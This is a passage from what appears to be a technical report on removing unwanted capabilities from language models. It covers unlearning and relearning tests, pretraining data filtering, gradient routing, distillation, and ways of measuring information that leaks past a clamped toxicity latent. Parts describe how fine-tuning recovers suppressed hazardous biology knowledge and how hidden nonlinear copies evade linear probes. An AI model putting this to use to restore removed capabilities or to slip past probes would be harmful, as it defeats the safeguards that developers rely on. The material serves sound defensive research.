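*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on three models that the unlearning methods that looked best before relearning showed the most recovery afterwards. In another case it reports, one method had damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Relearning raised the model's accuracy on the target by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%. Much of the apparent recovery was therefore probably the repair of a damaged model, which testing only the target would have missed.

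The strength of a relearning test also depends on the data used. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the removed knowledge did not resurface after fine-tuning on material the model was supposed to keep. This rules out accidental recovery from such fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on the removed material is a harder test.

### Filtering the training data

The surest way to get a model that never had a capability is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for sensitive biology topics in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtered models scored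 much lower on the sensitive topics, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on unwanted text, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since the Wikipedia text wasn't about the sensitive topics, the circuit-breaking models appear to have recovered knowledge they still held, while the filtered models appear to lack it.

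Filtering controls the knowledge stored in a model, but the model can still use information supplied in a prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, though no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

Filtering also depends on finding the unwanted text. A stricter filter removes more of it but also discards more useful material. A developer who wants both a restricted model and a full one has to train each separately.

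### Routing a capability into weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing trains a model on the unwanted text but is meant to confine what the model learns from it to a chosen set of weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Text labeled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining text updated all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

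This resembles Sparse Concept Anchoring, which reserves a dimension for a concept, but here the reserved part includes weights in every layer, which makes it harder for the capability to remain in the earlier computation.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an even mix of biology and other text and measured how much biology text each model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology.

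| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

RMU, which pushes the activations on unwanted text in a random direction, delayed relearning only a seventh as much as gradient routing did. The routed model relearned no faster than the filtered models, which show roughly how long fresh learning takes. But gradient routing had also made the model slightly worse in general, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute, and this could slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with filtered models of equal general ability, its later progress converged with that of the model trained with the weaker filter.

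The main advantage of gradient routing is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. They call this ratio "leakage", meaning information that ended up in the wrong weights. Once the reserved weights have specialised in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly updates those weights. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every token the filter misses.

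*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. The researchers added a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, so that developers could switch each subject on or off separately. They measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. Even a model that has never been trained on a subject scores well above zero, because general language skills help it predict any text.

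When half the training data had no labels, models with the modules switched off scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtered models (lower is better). With complete labels, switching off the modules worked about as well as filtering at every size, including after fine-tuning on 512 passages from each restricted subject. An unlearning method lost most of its effect in the same test.

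That fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, so it represents an attacker with limited resources. The two largest model sizes also had only one training run each. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. They also warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a capability if wanted capabilities depend on much of the same knowledge.

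### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

Filtering and routing both have to start before pretraining, but Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to treat a model that already exists. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of an existing one. If developers first suppress a capability in the existing model, the student copies outputs that don't display it and gets none of the old weights, where the capability may still be hidden.

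Lee and colleagues trained a student to copy the suppressed model after each of three unlearning methods. The student always relearned the capability more slowly than the model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The students of poorly suppressed models were less resistant to relearning. In the arithmetic task, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant than the others.

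Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then uses distillation to repair them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

The student starts with all of the old weights when α = 0 and almost none of them as α approaches 1. Larger values of α made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the relearning resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

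The results were weaker for Google's pretrained Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of sensitive knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

In principle, distillation could also make a clamp more durable. A student that copies a model whose toxicity latent is clamped to zero would get no training signal to learn a second toxicity latent that never affects the outputs. But if the second latent still produces toxic replies in some contexts, the student could learn to produce them too. Lee and colleagues suppressed capabilities by changing weights, so they did not test this.

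### Removing a behaviour instead of knowledge

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge or skills with a recognisable body of training text, such as biology or Korean. A malicious persona is harder to filter out of training data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the latents behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Removing all such text would also remove a lot of ordinary fiction.

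*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead targets behaviour that a model picks up during reinforcement learning, when it learns from scores for its own outputs. The method adds two small sets of weights to the model, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags an output as unintended behaviour, training does not update the weights to be kept and doubles the update to the weights to be discarded, which keeps the overall pressure to learn the same. The method routes a behaviour by what the model does, so developers do not have to identify the pretraining text it came from. It still depends on the detector, because an undetected example can update the weights that the developer intends to keep.

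## Measuring leakage in language models

A relearning test can show that a suppressed behaviour comes back, but not where in the model the information survived. A leakage measurement could help locate that information before anyone relies on a clamp. But researchers can't simply reuse the scores for concept bottleneck models, because those scores need things that language models lack.

### What the bottleneck scores require

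Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task and interconcept scores for a dataset in which every input has annotated concepts and one target label. A language model has no single target, because it predicts a new token at every position and people use it to translate, write code and moderate comments. A researcher could treat the next token as the target, but the score would then average over every token in the text. If a toxicity latent carried extra information that mattered only for rare threatening replies, the average would hardly change.

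The labels are also less complete, since nobody has labeled a large body of text with every concept a language model might represent. Missing labels, like the annotation errors discussed earlier, can make legitimate overlap look like leakage.

Meaning in text spreads over many tokens. The sentence "people like you should stay away from here" is toxic, although none of its words is toxic alone. A latent has a separate value at each token, so its score depends on whether researchers use the average, the maximum or the last value. Information also moves between tokens, and a measurement at the original token would miss what has been copied elsewhere. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, that ablating a first-letter latent has no effect in later layers because the model has already moved the information to the final token.

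There are also far more concepts, many of them correlated, so scoring every pair is impractical. Even a single comparison is difficult if it involves a whole activation, because mutual information estimators work badly on thousands of numbers at once. One popular estimator cannot give a value above the logarithm of the batch size, and the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

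### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes these problems and proposes a quantity that is easier to estimate. It measures how much a specified family of probes can learn about a concept, rather than how much an observer with unlimited computing power could.

Let V be the family, such as all linear classifiers. A probe f in the family receives an activation x and gives a probability to each possible value of the concept y. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best probe:

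H_V(y | x) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x).

If half of all comments are toxic, H_V(y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.35 bits, the activations contain 0.65 bits of linearly usable information about toxicity. By definition, every family of probes includes some that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

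Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between usable information and ordinary mutual information with encrypted messages. The messages contain full information about an opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting them creates usable information, whereas no computation can increase mutual information. The layers of a language model can also make information more usable. A linear probe may fail to find a concept at layer 20 but find it at layer 25, because the layers in between have converted the information into a simpler form. A researcher who clamps a latent at layer 20 should therefore probe the later layers too.

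Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimation error that depends on the number of examples and the complexity of the family. The bound is conservative, since with 100,000 labeled texts and probes that never give a probability below 1%, it is at least 0.11 bits at 95% confidence, even without the complexity term. In practice, researchers train a probe on some texts and measure its loss on others. Apart from sampling error, this gives a lower bound on usable information, because the trained probe can't have a lower expected loss than the best probe in its family.

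### A concept that a linear probe cannot read

The choice of family can determine the result. In the earlier example, half of all comments are toxic, and a number, z, is 0 on harmless comments and either −1 or +1, equally often, on toxic ones.

A linear probe computes wz + b and converts the result into a probability. With w = 1 and b = 0, it gives toxic comments a probability of 0.73 when z is +1 and 0.27 when z is −1. The losses are 0.45 and 1.89 bits, which average 1.17, worse than the 1 bit lost by always answering 50%. Any other nonzero w also does worse, because under cross-entropy the mistakes add more loss than the correct answers save. The best linear probe therefore has w = 0, and the linearly usable information is zero. A probe that receives z² gets 0 for every harmless comment and 1 for every toxic one, so it recovers the full bit.

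The result also depends on how researchers score the probe. A linear rule that calls a comment toxic when z is above 0.5 is right 75% of the time, since it correctly labels every harmless comment and half of the toxic ones. The claim that "linear probes fail" is therefore incomplete without the training loss and the measure of success.

### Equal means and linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The condition holds in the example, where the average of z is 0 for both toxic and harmless comments.

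One direction has a short proof. With a convex loss, replacing each activation with the average for its class never increases a linear probe's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the probe then receives the same input for every comment and can only make a constant guess. The averages are equal exactly when the concept has zero covariance with every number in the activation.

The LEACE method edits activations so that they meet this condition:

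r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction. It makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by average squared distance, of any linear edit that equalises the averages.

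In a test on biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance in BERT, an older language model. A classifier predicting each person's profession from the edited activations still reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before the edit. But LEACE would leave the variable z unchanged, because its average is already the same for toxic and non-toxic comments, and a probe with access to z² could still identify every toxic comment.

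*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance. Under those conditions, this steering is guaranteed to work only against linear probes.

Substantial nonlinear information about a concept can remain after linear erasure. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to facial attributes in four image networks. On the images used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. On new images, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Results from image networks don't show how much information would remain in a language model, but they do show that a linear probe's failure isn't evidence of full removal.

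Erasing nonlinear information is much harder than erasing linear information. Earlier methods fitted an eraser to one class of nonlinear functions, and the eraser often failed against others. Newer methods try to make the whole distribution of activations independent of the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless its users know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain an encrypted copy of the concept.

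### Readable information that the model does not use

A successful probe may read information that the model never uses. Karvonen and colleagues found that linear probes on the activations of Pythia-1B, a small language model, classified texts with 94% accuracy. Probes on an untrained version with random weights still reached 84%. The untrained network had not learned to use any concept, but its activations preserved enough of the input for a probe to classify it.

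Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a concept. Researchers erase the concept from the activations, let the model continue from the edited activations, and measure how much its predictions change. They then compare this change with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. If only erasing the concept changes the predictions, the model probably depended on the concept or on something closely tied to it.

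The choice of erasure method strongly affects the result. Elazar and colleagues used a method that trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it relies on, and repeats. Twenty rounds on one layer of BERT deleted 360 dimensions to remove grammatical categories such as "noun" and "verb", yet probes still performed above chance. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with the original method, but with LEACE it did the most at layer 11 and only mild damage before layer 8. Linear probes detect grammatical categories best in earlier layers, so a concept may matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to detect.

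*LEACE* extends the test to every layer. The researchers fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited activations to the next layer, and repeat. Fitting all the erasers on the original model could fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte after the researchers removed grammatical categories from four models. SAL is an older eraser that makes larger changes.

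| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical categories, LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Grammatical categories, SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Prediction from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had little effect, so the models depended on the information that LEACE removed. But the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much they depended on it. After LEACE, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a method that ignores context. A model that lacked only grammatical categories could still have used token frequencies, so part of the loss probably came from giving later layers activations unlike any they had received in training.

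A small effect is also ambiguous, because the model may use a nonlinear copy of the information that LEACE leaves in place, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Amnesic probing is therefore better at showing that a model uses some information than at showing that it doesn't.

### Benchmarks for SAE latents

Several existing scores measure how well latents separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues developed targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, which uses texts sorted into classes, such as biographies of dentists, attorneys and filmmakers. It works in three steps:

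1. Train a linear probe for each class on the model's activations.
2. Find the latents that contribute most to one class's probe and set them to zero.
3. Measure the accuracy of every probe again.

The score is the average fall in accuracy for the targeted probes minus the average fall for the others. If ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the others by 2, that class contributes 0.18.

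Both failures that matter for suppression can lower the TPP score. The dentist probe may keep working because information about dentists also exists outside the chosen latents, or the other probes may fail because the chosen latents also carry other information. A single score doesn't show which failure occurred. If accuracy falls by 20 points on the dentist probe and 18 points on the others, the score is 0.02, the same as for falls of 2 and 0.

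A related test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. Researchers then ablate latents related to gender and test the probe on a balanced set:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

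If ablation raises accuracy from 65% to 77% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation to zero because it is a stricter test than steering. A few strong latents may be enough to steer a concept that many latents represent, but zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the researchers have found all of them. Neither test measures how much information is left. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes in its account of spurious correlation removal that researchers don't retrain the probe after ablation. A new probe might read gender from other latents or from the reconstruction error, which both tests add back. The tests also use stored activations without running the rest of the model, so they can't show which information later layers use.

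RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, runs the model with selected latent values copied from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with the French language. This tests whether the latents control one attribute without disturbing others, but not whether the original information is gone.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with the two ablation scores, TPP and spurious correlation removal. With 50 ablated latents, one SAE's average TPP score was 0.094, and scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. TPP scores at this setting also fell as SAEs received more training. On artificial data with known concepts, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends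 against using either score to compare SAEs. These results are a strong reason to repeat each measurement and test it on data with a known answer, but they don't invalidate ablating latents and probing what remains.

The most reliable score in the audit was a version of sparse probing, which measures how well a probe can identify a concept from a few latents. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the strength of each probe's penalty by cross-validation. These changes could also improve leakage tests, which depend on well-trained probes too.

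### Monosemanticity scores

A latent is monosemantic if it represents one concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) briefly compares several proposed measures of monosemanticity. One of these, the Feature Monosemanticity Score from *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), measures how strongly a concept classifier depends on particular latents, using the change in the classifier's performance when researchers add or remove them. It requires concept labels.

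In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compare how a latent's values are distributed for different concepts. Their separability score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the distributions differ. For encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the score averaged 0.405 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and 0.680 for the latents of a large SAE.

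But a high score can indicate leakage. When the concepts are equally common, the divergence equals the mutual information between the latent's value and the concept. Suppose a "sport" latent outputs 0.9 for sports news and 0.1 for each of three other topics. Its score is √(0.81/2), or 0.64. A latent that outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four topics scores 1, the maximum, because its value identifies the topic. Fereidouni and colleagues make an exception for latents active on only one concept, which also score 1, but the score still can't distinguish a clean latent from one that encodes several concepts at different strengths.

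In the intervention experiments, one method reduced a latent's value in proportion to the probability that the target concept produced it, so a value with an 80% probability kept a fifth of its strength. This method removed concepts more selectively from SAE latents than from ordinary neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting whole latents to zero was more selective for SAE latents in only 19 of 40. The greater separation in SAE latents helped when an intervention treated different values of the same latent differently, which a clamp doesn't do.

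Other scores need no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second network to measure how similar the images that activate a latent are. Filus and Pokuciński found that the score depends heavily on the second network, since some networks represent almost all images as similar. They instead compare which other latents each image activates. If one image activates latents 1 to 4 and another activates latents 3 to 6, they share two of the six latents, a similarity of 0.33. Both scores measure whether a latent responds to similar things. A latent could score well and still miss half of the toxic comments, or vary with information that all those inputs share.

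Filus and Pokuciński also tested concept deletion. They trained a linear probe to recognise image classes from SAE latents, removed the latents with the largest weights for one class, and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. A large fall shows that this probe relied on those latents, but a new probe trained after the deletion might still recognise the class. A probe that uses only latents as input also can't detect information in the reconstruction error.

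| Instrument | Extra content in the unit | Concept content outside the unit | Use by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe perturbation | Partly | Partly, with the original probe | No |
| Spurious correlation removal | Partly | Partly, with the original probe | No |
| RAVEL | Partly | No | Yes, for copied values |
| Concept separability | Yes, but it can raise the score | No | No |
| Label-free coherence scores | Indirectly | No | No |
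| Concept deletion | No | Partly, among the latents | No |
| Amnesic probing | No | No | Yes, for what the eraser removes |

### A four-part protocol

None of these tools covers every way suppression can fail. This report combines existing methods into the protocol below, which is not a published or validated standard. The protocol tests a latent labeled with one concept, such as toxicity, and reports four results separately.

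1. **Extra content in the unit.** Choose attributes that the label should not reveal, such as a comment's topic or language. Measure how much the latent's value reveals about each one among toxic comments, then among harmless ones. A latent's value at one token is a single number, so a probe that sorts it into 50 ranges can capture almost any relationship.
2. **Concept content outside the unit.** Clamp the latent and train new probes to detect toxicity, using several families, layers and token positions. Compare the result with what the true labels of other concepts reveal about toxicity.
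3. **Use by later layers.** Keep the clamp on and erase the information that the new probes found. Check whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does after erasing random directions.
4. **Recoverability.** Test varied prompts, then fine-tune the model within a stated budget and compare it with a control that never had the behaviour, as in the relearning tests described earlier.

Probing, erasure and relearning tests can disagree. If probes detect toxicity after the clamp but erasing it changes nothing, the model may not be using that information on the test prompts, though further training could teach it to. If probes detect little but the behaviour returns quickly with further training, the probes may have missed a nonlinear copy, or the capability may remain in weights that the test texts didn't engage. Probes read activations only on particular texts, so they can't replace a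 relearning test.

### A worked case

In an example with invented numbers, half of all comments are toxic, so toxicity is a one-bit concept. The best probes recover 0.90 bits about toxicity from the activations. After a researcher clamps the toxicity latent to zero and trains new probes, the new probes recover 0.65 bits.

Some of that is legitimate overlap with concepts such as insults and threats. A classifier that receives only the true labels of the other concepts gains 0.20 bits. The excess outside the unit is

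0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 bits.

Half of the initially readable information is therefore still readable and not explained by the known overlap with other concepts. Accuracy would measure the leakage less precisely. If each probe is equally reliable on every comment, 0.90 bits corresponds to about 99% accuracy and 0.65 bits to about 93%. The clamp removed more than a quarter of the readable information but lowered the probes' accuracy by only about six percentage points.

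The fall of 0.25 bits measures only the information that the probes could not recover elsewhere. The latent by itself might have revealed 0.70 bits, most of which other latents duplicated.

The third part of the protocol would test whether the model uses the remaining information. Suppose a set of difficult prompts produces toxic replies 30% of the time without the clamp and 4% with it. If erasing the remaining information lowers this to 1%, while erasing random directions leaves it at 4%, the later layers were probably using some of that information. In the fourth part, training on 200 examples might restore the original rate, while a control model needs 2,000. The clamp would then have suppressed the behaviour on most prompts without making it hard to recover.

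### Subtracting and conditioning

The figure of 0.45 comes from subtraction. A researcher could instead ask how much the activations add for someone who already knows the other labels. In symbols, with a for the activations after the clamp, t for toxicity and l for the other labels, the two quantities are

subtracting: I(a; t) − I(l; t)

conditioning: I(a, l; t) − I(l; t).

As with the earlier leakage measures, conditioning never gives a smaller result. Suppose the activations and labels together reveal 0.75 bits, because the labels include some insults the model failed to detect. Conditioning then gives 0.55 bits instead of 0.45. The two results are equal only if the labels add nothing to what the probes already extract. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a version of conditioning for usable information, which is defined relative to a stated family of probes.

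The difference can be much larger. He et al. give an extreme case in which an activation records only whether two independent yes-or-no properties differ. If the properties are "toxic" and "political", neither the activation nor the political label alone reveals anything about toxicity, so subtraction gives zero. But the two together determine whether the comment is toxic, so conditioning gives one bit. A later layer could also recover toxicity this way if another part of the model represents whether the comment is political.

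He and colleagues also found a large difference in real data. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from X-ray embeddings meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.886. The best attack on the erased embeddings reached 0.804, which suggests that they leaked nothing beyond what the diagnosis reveals. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack reached 0.771, far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

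In the earlier example, half of toxic comments are insults, and no harmless comment is. Suppose a readout is 1 for insults and 0 for everything else, so its average is 0.5 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones. Linear erasure of toxicity must make these averages equal. It can do this and keep the difference between insults and other toxic comments by lowering the readout by 0.5 for every toxic comment. The readout is then 0.5 for insults, −0.5 for other toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones. The averages match, but among comments that aren't insults, the readout now separates toxic from harmless perfectly.

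He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. When two yes-or-no concepts are correlated, an eraser can't hide one from linear probes both overall and within each group defined by the other, unless it also destroys the linear information about the other. Their alternative to LEACE hides the concept within each group but leaves the overall correlation in place. On the X-rays, it cut the loss in linear diagnostic AUC from 0.176 to 0.042, with almost the same leakage within groups as LEACE.

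Conditioning is the more cautious choice for suppression, because later layers can combine remaining traces of toxicity with other concepts in the same activation. But it needs texts labeled for every relevant concept. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and many will be too rare for separate probes, so a single probe that receives the labels as extra inputs is more practical. Like the earlier scores, both results depend on which concepts have labels.

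### Controls

Clamping almost any active latent disturbs the activations, so researchers should repeat the measurement with random latents. These should be active about as often and as strongly as the toxicity latent, because zeroing a latent that is never active changes nothing. If clamping the random latents lowers the readable information from 0.90 to 0.89 bits on average, nearly all of the 0.25-bit fall is specific to the toxicity latent. If the average drops to 0.70 bits instead, most of the 0.25-bit fall is general damage.

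Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can appear to learn when there is nothing to learn. The probe should recover about zero bits on new texts, but it may score higher if related texts share a label and appear in both the training and test data. For example, it might pick up features of a discussion thread and associate them with that thread's label. Researchers can prevent this by keeping each thread or writer in one part of the data. He and colleagues did this with patients, and also used shuffled labels to estimate the noise in their measurements. They counted an attack as leakage only if its AUC exceeded 0.523 on the face images or 0.578 on the smaller X-ray dataset.

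Retraining the probes after the clamp is essential because an old probe may depend on the clamped latent and fail even though other latents contain the same information. In the worked case, an old probe might recover 0.10 bits and a new one 0.65. An old probe can even score below zero, because a change in the activations can make it confidently wrong. The new probes also need different texts from those used to fit the LEACE eraser in the third part of the protocol. On those fitting texts, a linear probe must fail by construction, so its failure is no evidence about other texts.
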